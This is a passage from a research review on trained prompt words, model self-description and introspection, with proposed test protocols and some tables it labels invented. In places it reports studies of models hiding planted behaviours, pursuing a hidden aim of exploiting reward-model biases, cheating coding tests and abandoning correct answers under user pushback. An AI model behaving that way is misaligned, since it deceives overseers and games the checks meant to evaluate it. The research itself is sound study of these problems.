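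Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the long descriptions often work as well as the trained words. The averages of 92% and 83% support this, but they understate the disagreement because the overshoot on wrong answers offsets part of the shortfall on using "like". The average absolute difference between a description and its word is 18 points. Five of the seven descriptions are within 20 points of their words, and four are within 5.

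A low score doesn't always mean that a description is wrong. "Detailed" is a reasonable word for long, thorough answers, but Gemma's default answers already run to 778 words, and asking for detail didn't lengthen them. The learned word closed only 36% of the gap between the default answers and the training answers. A description shouldn't be marked down for failing to do what the learned word can't do either, so the word's own score is a better target than the training answers.

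### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

Plug-in evaluation grew out of an informal experiment with an early version of the single-sentence word. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms, without forcing how the reply began. Gemma invented an etymology, saying the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six others. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* recounts that the researchers first thought the list was a failure, because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise".

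They tried "lack" anyway, and it cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym because it affects models much as the learned word does, although people see no connection in meaning. Models split words into pieces, so the researchers also checked whether "lack" shares a piece with a real synonym such as "laconic", and found no such overlap.

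The later tests suggest that not just any odd noun would have shortened the answers. "Record", another of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word, left the average at 42.8 sentences, and "citation" only reduced it to 37.1. But "text" reduced it to 17.7 and "assertion" to 13.1, so "lack" wasn't exceptional. Hewitt and colleagues don't report results for random words, so it's unclear how often an unrelated noun would have an effect this large.

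By the formula in the table, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap, less than "statement" did. The sentence count may understate how brief the answers were. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu has six sentences but only 11 words, because most of the sentences are single words, such as "Mascarpone." and "Coffee." *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* calls "lack" a better descriptor of the learned word than "single-sentence", because explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. That could be right about the tone, but the learned word, unlike "lack", reliably produces one or two sentences.

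Machine-only synonyms are useful for controlling a model but barely help a reader understand the learned word. Even someone who knew that "lack" worked would have to look at the answers to find out what it did. Hewitt and colleagues also count "unrivaled" as machine-only, since asking for an unrivaled answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery. They find "nonfunctional" more intuitive. Which synonyms count as machine-only depends on the reader, and the paper doesn't test which ones make sense to people.

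### A second model, and some invented words

In December 2025, Park and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with their two words in Mistral 7B, and the replies were easier to read than Gemma's. Mistral's synonyms for "~kidmode", the word trained on answers for young schoolchildren, included "childlike", "simple" and "uncomplicated". Those for "~short" included "brief", "concise" and "succinct". Both words began as "general", and this starting word seems to have left traces here too. Mistral's output twice described the synonyms for "~short" as similar in meaning to "Average".

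When asked to describe "~kidmode" answers, Mistral sometimes used words that don't exist, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have built a new word from meaningful parts, with "poor" meaning unadorned, or may have produced it in a failed attempt to write "~kidmode" itself. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they had not prevented the model from writing its learned words, but "~kidmode" never appeared in the answers it was trained on.

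The second account seems more likely, as it also covers "Mutexpoitary", which has no obvious parts to do with children or simplicity. It would also fit Gemma's substitution of "accurate" for a word it couldn't write. Park and colleagues don't report a plug-in test, though one would have been easy. If "Give me a poornessily answer" made Mistral's answers more childlike, the invented word would carry some of the meaning. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 turn the questionnaire replies into long descriptions for plug-in evaluation, but they report no scores for these. The descriptions are readable, but it is unknown whether they work as prompts.

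The study mainly aimed to compare learned words with LoRA fine-tuning, which adds a small correction to the model's weights. Both methods used the same answers, loss and learning rate. The table also includes the English instruction used to produce the training answers.

| | "~short": gap closed | "~kidmode": gap closed | Trained numbers | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
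| Learned word | 95.5% | 69.2% | 4,096 | 50 and 54 |
| LoRA | −16.5% (86.9% by the median) | 60.3% | 3,407,872 | 80 and 89 |
| English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% | none | none |

The average for LoRA on "~short" is negative because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. This probably reflects poor LoRA settings more than a general weakness, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't search for better ones. The training also differed, with ten passes through the data for "~kidmode" and five for its LoRA counterpart. The comparison still supports the claim that a word can compete with a far larger set of trained numbers while using fewer resources. A LoRA correction also has no name, so a researcher can't ask the model for its synonyms or use it in a sentence.

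In the last row, the English instruction did as well as the learned word on short answers and clearly better on child-friendly ones. A learned word may add little when people can already describe what they want, so the case for using one rests on concepts like good_M, for which they have no description.

### From a good score to a meaning

A description that closes the same share of the gap as the word may still not capture what the word means, even when the score is perfect, because the score measures only one property.

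For single-sentence answers, the long description and the learned word both closed 98% of the gap. But the description also allows the sentence to be "an exact quote", and several of Gemma's questionnaire replies also describe such answers as quotations. The training answers were single sentences that answered the question, and they didn't have to be quotations. The idea of quoting may have come from the starting word "accurate", by way of "exact" and "verbatim". Counting sentences can't detect this error, because a quoted sentence still counts as one sentence.

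Something similar happens with flattery. The instruction behind the training answers was only to flatter the user. The description correctly includes compliments to the user, but it also has the model describe its own responses with at least three superlatives and emphasise its own capacity for deep understanding. Gemini's score for flattery was 8.5 with the description and 8.7 with the word, so the added self-praise apparently had little effect on the score.

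Percentages can also make different behaviour look alike. On short text, the learned word scored 105% and the description 110%, but answers averaged 54.0 words with the learned word and 22.6 with the description, less than half as many. The difference almost disappears in the percentages because the default answers average 787 words.

A description that overshoots the learned word also fails to match it. On wrong answers, the description closed 127% of the gap, with an average wrongness score of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the learned word and 7.6 for the training answers. This suggests that the description means something different from the word, though the higher score would be a success if the aim were to produce wrong answers. The training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but Gemini's description never mentions factual error. It calls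 for random words and strings of characters, which a judge will naturally mark as thoroughly wrong. A reader of the description would expect the word to produce gibberish and might not watch for a fluent, plausible falsehood.

The refusal description closed 76% of the gap without mentioning refusal. It is a request for vague, incomplete or nonsensical output, and part of it applies only when a placeholder for the learned word appears in the user's message. The training answers were refusals that gave a made-up excuse. Gibberish and an excuse both leave the question unanswered, which may be enough for a high refusal score.

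### Who worked out the meaning?

Another doubt is that Gemini, the second model, can work out the concept from how Gemma writes, even if Gemma's description of itself is wrong. Every prompt in the questionnaire contains the training request, so Gemma's replies show the behaviour as well as describing it.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for using "like", and the replies support them. When asked what such responses are, Gemma described a focus on individual elements, or a single isolated thought, which again sounds like the starting word. It didn't mention "like", though its replies used the word heavily. Gemini's description does mention it, as one of several "informal fillers", along with a solitary and introspective tone. That description closed 32% of the gap, which may be due mostly to Gemini's observation, since Gemma's own synonyms closed 5% at best.

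The same thing may have contributed to the score of 100% for flattery. None of Gemma's three replies about what flattering responses are mentions praise. Gemma called them almost robotic and overly formal in one reply, and clever and playful in the other two. It mentioned warmth and admiration in other replies, so its self-description wasn't entirely wrong. But the replies also praise the user's curiosity and brilliance throughout, which Gemini almost certainly noticed.

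A simple control would measure how much the self-verbalization adds. A researcher could give Gemini ordinary answers that Gemma wrote with the learned word, on topics such as recipes or history, and leave out any questions about the word itself. If Gemini's description of those answers did as well in plug-in evaluation as the one from the questionnaire, the self-verbalization would have contributed nothing beyond a sample of the behaviour. The description could still be useful, but it would be an outside observer's account, limited to what an observer can notice.

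That limit matters most for good_M, because it is meant to reveal criteria people have overlooked. To plug in a description of good_M, a researcher would ask for answers that fit it and have Gemma rate them. Those ratings would also be less informative than a count of words or sentences, because "extremely good_M" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, close to the 4 that Gemma tends to give anyway. Answers written to fit "helpful and never refuses" might average 3.8, and so might answers written to fit "long and enthusiastic". Plug-in evaluation would then accept both descriptions, although they imply different ratings for a short, helpful answer.

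## Checking reports against preferences whose content is known

A description of good_M is hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer. One solution is to train a preference into a model, so that the researcher knows what an accurate description would contain. If the researcher picks this preference at random, the model can't describe it correctly just by guessing what people or language models usually prefer.

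Guessing is a problem when nobody has planted the preference. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models from six developers behaved in nine sets of tests, including how often they gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Each model also predicted its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But a model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. So even the reports that matched behaviour seem to have drawn mostly on general knowledge of AI assistants. A model that describes its standard for answers as "clear, accurate and helpful" could also be right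 because of that general knowledge.

### One hundred imagined agents

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 agents, each of whom chooses between two things of a particular kind. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The value of an option is

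U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is an attribute, rescaled by its range, and each w is its weight. The agent always picks the option with the higher value. The training data consisted of 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in total, and never included the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help.

Training might not have instilled the weights perfectly, so Plunkett and colleagues had to find out which weights the models really used. They had each model make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted a logistic regression:

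log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = v₀ + v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v₅d₅

Here d₁ is the difference between options A and B on the first attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and v₁ is the weight the model gives that attribute. The constant v₀ absorbs any general tendency to pick A. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then presented ten more choices for each agent, but instead of asking the model to choose, they asked it to report how heavily it weighted each attribute. They asked each question in a separate conversation so the model couldn't look back at its choices and work out the weights from them. The table shows the correlations between the average reported weights and the weights recovered from the model's choices.

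| Preferences | Model giving the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted | After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted | After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Already present | Before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Already present | After training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

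The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used (first row), so the trained models' accuracy can't come from guessing. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on the correct weights for 50 agents, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the two groups, so the improvement can't come from memorising the answers. They note that the best figure found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

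The last two rows concern 100 agents who had not appeared in any training data. To choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, a model had to rely on its own idea of what he would like. These preferences are closer to good_M because nobody planted them, but common sense can again help a model report them. A model that expects people to dislike sugary cereal can use this expectation both to choose and to report, without knowing anything about how it chooses. The rise to about 0.7 is harder to explain this way, though training may have partly taught the models to use the scale better. Comparing each model's reports with another model's, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would help.

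### What a correlation of 0.54 leaves unexplained

The square of 0.54 is 0.29, so GPT-4o's reports account for 29% of the variation in the weights it used and leave 71% unexplained. At 0.75 they would account for 56%. If both sets of weights followed a normal distribution around zero, the chance that a reported weight has the correct sign would be

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.54, the models would get the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time, and with 0.75 about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. So even after training on accurate reports, they would get nearly one in four wrong, although most of these would be weak preferences.

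Some of the disagreement may come from error in the recovered weights, since each set of five was estimated from only 50 choices. But such error would also have lowered the correlation between the recovered and planted weights, which was 0.84. Even if error were the only reason that correlation was below 1, correcting for it would raise 0.54 only to 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64.

Correlation also doesn't measure some errors that matter to a reader. If a model reported every weight 30 points too high, it would report a mild dislike of long answers as a mild liking, but the correlation would stay the same.

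### Where an accurate report can come from

A model doesn't have to inspect its own computation to report its preferences accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training models on choices may also have taught them to give matching reports. They built on an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as risky choices, without describing the behaviour. Lindsey recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model trained to take risks described how it tends to choose between lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

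Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but point out that a model could give such reports by retrieving a stored fact about itself, without monitoring how it makes a decision. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests how training might make this possible. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. It then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question its training had never included. The paper attributes this to the model having come to associate the word with the prompt, so that it gave the same word when asked about the prompt.

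A stored description of a model's behaviour is good enough for someone who only wants accuracy, until the behaviour changes. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions but also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning. Anyone who trains a model on accurate reports should therefore measure its choices again afterwards.

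Training a learned word does not change the model's weights, so it is useful to know how little training can produce an accurate self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-one LoRA correction is enough. Lindsey describes a similar result with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states. Models could report a preference for risk even when training had changed only the vector. Lindsey takes this as evidence that such reports come at least partly from introspection.

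A simpler possibility is that a vector representing risk makes risky options more likely in a choice and the word "risk" more likely in a description, without either effect depending on the other. A learned word's embedding could work the same way, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret learned words. But risk is a single familiar concept, and a standard with several differently weighted parts may be much harder to put into words.

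### Smaller models did worse

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, using LoRA to plant the preferences of 100 characters. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to make the right choices, with correlations of about 0.9 between planted and recovered weights. But only the largest began to report the planted preferences accurately, and only late in training. Between an early and a later checkpoint of a tuned version, the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for choices and from about 0.25 to 0.83 for reports.

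In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation for reports was negative, so the reports tended to point in the wrong direction. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. They also tested two sizes of Gemma-4, and only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, was accurate in both its choices and its reports.

This is a bad sign for good_M, because the Gemma model behind it is also small. If the result carries over, a small model's account of its own standard could be worse than no account.

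A learned word may have an advantage because its embedding enters the model before the first layer. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a Qwen model, its reports of its preferences became much more accurate than when they trained all the layers. Training only later layers didn't have this effect. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model has to store a preference early enough for the mechanisms it already uses to describe things to draw on it. Entering early doesn't guarantee, though, that later layers will turn an embedding into an accurate description.

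Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a shared cause behind choices and reports. For 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, they estimated how much each part of a small LoRA correction contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns match. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't determine whether a particular model's reports are accurate. They suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right answer through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

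### Training models to describe what they have learned

Other researchers train models to report learned behaviour. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended it to larger models and more varied behaviours in *Introspection Adapters*. Shenoy and colleagues planted a known behaviour in each of several hundred copies of one model. They then trained a single LoRA correction, the introspection adapter, that made each copy describe its behaviour. They also applied the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

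One test used 56 models with hidden behaviours that had also been trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Another test used a model with dozens of habits that all served the hidden aim of exploiting biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model reported 2 of 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but never mentioned the aim. A similar result for good_M would show that a model favours headings and long introductions, but not the standard behind those preferences.

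When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models that had none of the behaviours it was trained on, it also often made them falsely claim one of those behaviours. A fluent description of good_M from an adapter could therefore reflect the adapter's training more than Gemma's standard.

### The same test for a learned word

There seems to be no published study that plants weights for the qualities of an answer and then trains a word on the model's ratings. But researchers have already developed most of the parts, and could combine them as follows:

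1. Choose a few measurable qualities of answers, such as length and the number of examples, and draw a random weight for each. Fine-tune a model to rate answers by these weights without showing it the weights.
2. Have the model rate new answers, and use regression to recover the weights it uses.
3. Freeze the model, have it write and rate several answers to each of many instructions, and train a word on the resulting preference pairs.
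4. Recover the word's own weights. For many pairs of prepared answers, compute how much adding the word to the instruction changes the probability of one answer relative to the other. Then use regression to relate these changes to differences in the qualities.
5. Ask the model what the word means, using the questionnaire method. Have someone who doesn't know the planted weights turn the description into a weight for each quality.
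6. Repeat the whole procedure with many random sets of weights.

The regression in the second step also works for preferences that nobody planted. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used it to recover the weights that 19 judge models gave to 87 attributes of answers, leaving out ties. It also simulated judges with identical weights to measure how much the fitted weights would differ through noise alone.

The fourth step needs a comparison with ordinary words. Africa and Holmes tested one-word prompts on the OLMo model before fine-tuning it, and every word, including "thing", shifted the model towards reckless answers about as much as their trained word did.

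Planting a preference may also give the model a stored description of it. The model could then describe the preference correctly when asked about the word, even if the word had captured none of it. To check for this, a researcher could train the word in a copy of the model from before planting, using the planted model's ratings. The copy has no planted preference to describe, so a correct description could come only from the word and the answers the word produces.

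If the planted preference is in a LoRA correction, the researcher can also test engagement by removing the correction and checking whether the word still changes the answers in the same way. If it does, the word doesn't depend on the planted preference.

### An example with four qualities

Suppose a researcher plants weights for four qualities, each measured from 0 to 1, and gets the invented results below. The last column shows the weights a reader inferred from the description "detailed, formal answers with plenty of examples".

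| Quality | Planted | Used in ratings | Carried by the word | Read from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Length | −60 | −40 | 20 | 60 |
| Formality | 40 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Hedging | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between weights is high at each step but lower across the last two steps combined. It is above 0.99 between the planted weights and those used in ratings, 0.89 between those used in ratings and the word's, and 0.90 between the word's and the description's. Between the weights used in ratings and the description's, it is only 0.66, and the description has the wrong sign for length.

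The error came from the preference pairs, because answers with more examples are usually longer. If one answer is 0.5 higher than another on both examples and length, its rating is 100 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 30 points higher. The chosen answers therefore tend to be long even though the model penalises length, and the learned word comes to represent length as well as examples. The model then describes the word as "detailed", which makes length seem even more important.

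A reader who trusted the description would make wrong predictions. For example, two answers might be equally formal and hedged, but one scores 0.5 for examples and 0.2 for length, while the other scores 0.6 and 0.9. On these two qualities, the model gives the shorter answer 50 − 8 = 42 points and the longer one 60 − 36 = 24. The description's weights would give them 62 and 114, so the reader would expect the model to prefer the longer answer. The researcher could avoid this error by including more pairs in which examples and length vary separately.

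The example also shows why one set of planted weights isn't enough. With four qualities and normally distributed weights, a description unrelated to the model's standard is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1, so it would reach 0.66 or more about 17% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling 500 weights from their 100 agents.

### From planted preferences to existing ones

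A planted standard is probably easier to describe than one a model already has, because it has a few parts with fixed weights and the researcher has just trained the model on it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of work on introspection adapters. The researchers collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests had changed from the original model's, whether or not anyone had intended a change. Adapters trained to report these changes also worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. So trained reporting isn't limited to planted behaviour, but the researchers still had to measure the true changes to train the adapters.

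Shenoy and colleagues compared new and existing behaviour more directly. Models reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies when the researchers planted them after training an adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had the behaviour before the adapter's training. Gemma's standard for answers also existed before anyone trained good_M, so a success rate measured on planted standards would probably overstate how well the method recovers Gemma's own. A failure would be more informative, because a method that can't recover four planted weights gives researchers little reason to trust its description of a standard with an unknown number of parts.

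## Testing a word when the true criteria are unknown

Nobody planted Gemma's standard for answers, so researchers can't compare good_M with known weights. They can still check whether good_M predicts judgements that weren't used to train it. To do this, they need a way to use the word to rank existing answers, including those written by people and other models.

### A score from the word

Take an instruction x that contains the word, such as a question followed by "Give me a response you think is good_M", and a finished answer y. Compute the answer's log-probability with the trained embedding E_w in the word's place, and again with the embedding the word had before training, E_0. The difference is the word's implied score:

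s(y) = log p(y | x, E_w) − log p(y | x, E_0)

A positive score means that training the word made this answer more probable. A program feeds the model the answer, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and adds up the logarithms. The model doesn't have to generate the answer, so it doesn't matter who wrote it.

The implied score comes from DPO, the method on which the word's loss builds. DPO starts from the problem of raising a reward r(x, y) while keeping a model close to where it began. If β sets the cost of moving away, the best solution gives each answer the probability

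p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where p₀ is the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [ p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to one instruction, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. A researcher can therefore compute an implicit reward from any change in a model's probabilities. For a learned word, p* is the frozen model with E_w in the word's place, and p₀ is the same model with E_0 there, so the implicit reward is β × s(y).

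Training acts on this quantity directly. The first term of the loss that Hewitt and colleagues used is −log σ( β[ s(y_c) − s(y_r) ] ), once a misprinted sign is corrected. This term falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Counting how often the score orders new pairs correctly is therefore an ordinary held-out test, like those developers run on reward models.

Subtracting the second log-probability removes much of what makes an answer likely regardless of the request, such as common phrases. It also removes any effect the starting word has in the same position. Africa and Holmes instead compared their trained word with an empty prompt. By the implied score, their training on OLMo would have added almost nothing, because the starting word "thing" had about as much effect as the trained word.

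Researchers should decide in advance whether to score an answer by its total gain in log-probability or by its gain per token, because the two can rank answers differently. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 20-token answer from −40 to −38 and that of a 150-token answer from −300 to −295. The long answer has the higher total score (5 against 2), but the short one has the higher score per token (0.10 against 0.03). The total is the natural choice for the main test because the loss uses totals. Researchers should also report the per-token result, because a finding that holds for only one of the two scores may be mostly about length.

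### A proposed protocol

No published study seems to have tested a learned word in this way against a model's own judgements, so what follows is a proposal. It has four steps:

1. Train the word on the model's ratings, but test it on the model's choices between two answers.
2. Use new instructions, with answers by people and other models.
3. Edit answers one property at a time, and see whether the model's judgement and the word's score change together.
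4. Put the word in a judging prompt and ask the model which answer it fits better.

Chehbouni and colleagues describe standards from the social sciences that explain why the test needs several steps. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't also pick up something else. Most early studies of judge models checked only convergent validity, by correlating the models' scores with human ones. A learned word could pass such a test by tracking length, if the model's choices happened to favour long answers. The edits in the third step are meant to detect this.

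Testing a word on the model's choices guards against one that reflects a quirk of the rating prompt. As before, only pairs where the model picks the same answer in both orders should count. A model's ratings and choices can disagree, so it also helps to measure how often its ratings favour the answer it chooses. If they do so for only 70% of pairs, a word that matches 64% of the choices has captured most of what could be learned from the ratings, but if they do so for 95%, the word has missed a lot.

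The choice of answers matters as much, because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. A word that meant only "don't refuse" would do well on a test set with refusals in half its pairs, so the researcher should report results separately for pairs in which both answers comply. Using one pair per instruction keeps the results independent. The judging prompt should again leave out the writers' names.

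### Editing one property at a time

Two answers to the same instruction usually differ in many ways, as Gemma's two answers about the stock market did. To isolate one difference, a researcher could write two 60-word answers to that question that have the same tone and list the same causes, with one accepting the question's premise and the other correcting it.

The table shows invented results for four kinds of edit. Each kind has 100 pairs, and each pair is an answer and an edited copy of it.

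| Edit | Pairs in which the model chooses the edited copy | Pairs in which the word scores the edited copy higher |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the main point in a closing paragraph | 52 | 81 |
| Accept a false premise instead of correcting it | 78 | 74 |
| Replace a correct figure with a wrong one | 21 | 48 |
| Replace a few words with synonyms | 50 | 51 |

With 100 pairs, chance alone moves a count by about 5 in either direction, so 48, 50, 51 and 52 are all consistent with no preference. This word captures the model's preference for answers that accept false premises, but it misses the preference for correct figures and adds a preference for length that the model doesn't have. An overall agreement rate would combine these results into one number, which might be high if the test set contained many false premises and few factual errors.

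The synonym edits show how much the judgements and scores change when nothing important does. They are necessary because an edit can make a text awkward, and a model might reject the edited copy for that reason. Awkward phrasing affects the implied score less, since it lowers the log-probability under both embeddings. The researcher can also add errors to some correct answers and fix the errors in some incorrect ones, so that the edited copy isn't always the worse one.

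Some properties are hard to isolate. A longer answer usually says more, and padding it with repetition tests the effect of repetition as well as length. The researcher could lengthen answers in several ways, such as adding repetition, extra examples or politeness, and attribute an effect to length only if every method produces it. Changing one property at a time can also miss criteria that depend on one another. For example, a model might reward detail only when the answer is correct, and the researcher would have to change both properties in the same answer to find out.

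### Asking the model which answer is more good_M

The implied score depends on how the word affects what the model would write. The fourth step tests whether the model can also use the word to judge answers, by asking it a question such as "Which of these two answers is more good_M?"

Good_M may well fail, as words trained only on requests usually did in Africa and Holmes's pilot study. If it does, the word could still help predict the model's grades, because a researcher could use the implied score.

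A pass would need checking too, because a model that doesn't understand the unfamiliar word might just pick the better answer, and its replies would then match its ordinary choices perfectly. The researcher can detect this by asking which answer is less good_M, since a model that ignores the word will tend to pick the same answer again. Replacing the word's embedding with a random one in the same question also shows how often the model falls back on its usual judgement.

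A model may describe a word inaccurately even when the word works in a judging prompt. Africa and Holmes trained their later words on questions as well as requests. Except for the words for harassment, these scored at least 0.93 out of 1 for recognising and comparing the intended behaviour. But when they asked Gemma what its word for reckless sports advice meant, the most common of its 90 one-word replies were "understand" (30 times) and "lied" (19 times). Qwen did somewhat better, giving a few replies such as "risky" and "careless", although its most common reply was "imbalance". The judging test therefore can't replace a separate test of the description.

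### What to compare the word with

A good result for one word means little until we run the same test on other words. The table lists five controls and the explanation each one helps rule out.

| Control | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| The English word "good" | Gemma already had a word that does as much |
| A random embedding with the same norm | Any unfamiliar word in that sentence has the effect |
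| A word trained on shuffled labels | Training on Gemma's answers has the effect, whatever their ratings |
| A word trained on another model's ratings | The word captures a standard that most models share |
| The same word trained again from several random seeds | One lucky run produced the result |

The researcher puts each control into the same sentence as good_M and scores it against the same baseline, the starting embedding E_0. For example, the score for "good" is the log-probability with "good" minus the log-probability with E_0.

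The random embedding needs the same norm as good_M because Hewitt and colleagues noticed that embeddings had unusually large norms after training. Random embeddings need no training, so the researcher can try a hundred of them and see where good_M falls in the range. Africa and Holmes found that much of an untrained word's effect can come from its presence alone. In their fine-tuned models, a typical ordinary token moved the hidden states 45 to 98% as far as a random embedding did in the same direction, and 12 to 40% as far as the trained word did.

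To shuffle the labels, the researcher swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the training pairs, then trains a control word in the same way. Swapping exactly half is better than tossing a coin for each pair. With only 50 pairs, about one set of coin tosses in ten would leave at least 60% of the labels correct, and the control word would retain some of the real preference.

A word trained on shuffled labels may still learn what Gemma's answers look like in general, because the second term of the loss makes the chosen answers, all of which Gemma wrote, more probable regardless of the rejected ones. If Gemma also prefers other people's answers when they resemble its own, this control will agree with Gemma's choices more than half the time. Good_M therefore has to exceed the control's agreement rate rather than 50%.

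For the fourth control, another model rates the same answers, and the researcher trains a second word in Gemma on those ratings. The researcher then tests how well each word predicts each model's choices. If good_M predicts Gemma's choices no better than the second word does, good_M has probably captured what most models consider a good answer. The strongest result would be a crossover, in which each word predicts the choices of the model whose ratings it was trained on better than the other word does.

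Words trained in the same way can have very different effects. In one of Africa and Holmes's tasks, models learned to cheat by writing code that merely reproduced the expected test result. Africa and Holmes trained four words in the same way for this task and fine-tuned Qwen with each. The fine-tuned models cheated without being asked to in 4 to 14% of cases, depending on the word, while repeating only the fine-tuning changed the rate by about 1 percentage point. The words' accuracy on held-out questions didn't predict which would do well. On sports and financial advice, the choice of word hardly mattered. Nobody has published a second training run of good_M, so it is unknown how much its effects would vary between runs.

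### An invented result with 200 pairs

Suppose Gemma chose the same answer in both orders for 200 pairs. The implied score of good_M favours the chosen answer in 128 of them (64%), compared with 122 (61%) for "good" and 104 (52%) for the word trained on shuffled labels.

Guessing would give 100 correct on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. Good_M therefore scored four standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence that it carries some information about Gemma's choices. "Good" scored three standard deviations above chance, and the shuffled word scored well within the range expected from guessing.

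The comparison between good_M and "good" needs more care, because both words faced the same pairs. The table shows how their results overlap.

| | "Good" agrees with Gemma | "Good" disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good_M agrees with Gemma | 104 | 24 | 128 |
| Good_M disagrees | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

Good_M and "good" are both right on 104 pairs and both wrong on 54, so only the other 42 pairs can show which word is better. Good_M is right on 24 of them and "good" on 18. If the words were equally accurate, each of these 42 pairs would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 18 would then occur 44% of the time, so this result doesn't establish that Good_M is better.

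The result doesn't refute it either. The estimated advantage is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +9. Good_M would have needed to win 28 of the 42 pairs to pass the usual 5% threshold. If its true advantage is 3 points and the words keep giving different results this often, a test would need about 1,800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. A test with 50 answers, like the original one, would have almost no chance of detecting it.

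The comparison with shuffled labels depends on how many pairs both words got right, which can't be worked out from the totals. If the two words succeeded independently, good_M alone would be right on about 61 pairs and the shuffled word alone on about 37. A gap of that size would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Together, the comparisons suggest that good_M captures something from the ratings, but perhaps nothing that "good" didn't already express.

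The researcher could then read the 42 pairs. If good_M's 24 wins mostly involved answers that accept a false premise, that pattern would suggest what good_M has learned beyond "good". But with only 42 pairs, the pattern could be accidental, so the researcher should test it on new edited pairs before believing it.

### Looking for the evaluation inside the model

Even if the word clearly outperformed every control, it could still be tracking properties that usually go with high ratings instead of engaging Gemma's evaluation. Evidence from the model's hidden states could help distinguish these two explanations.

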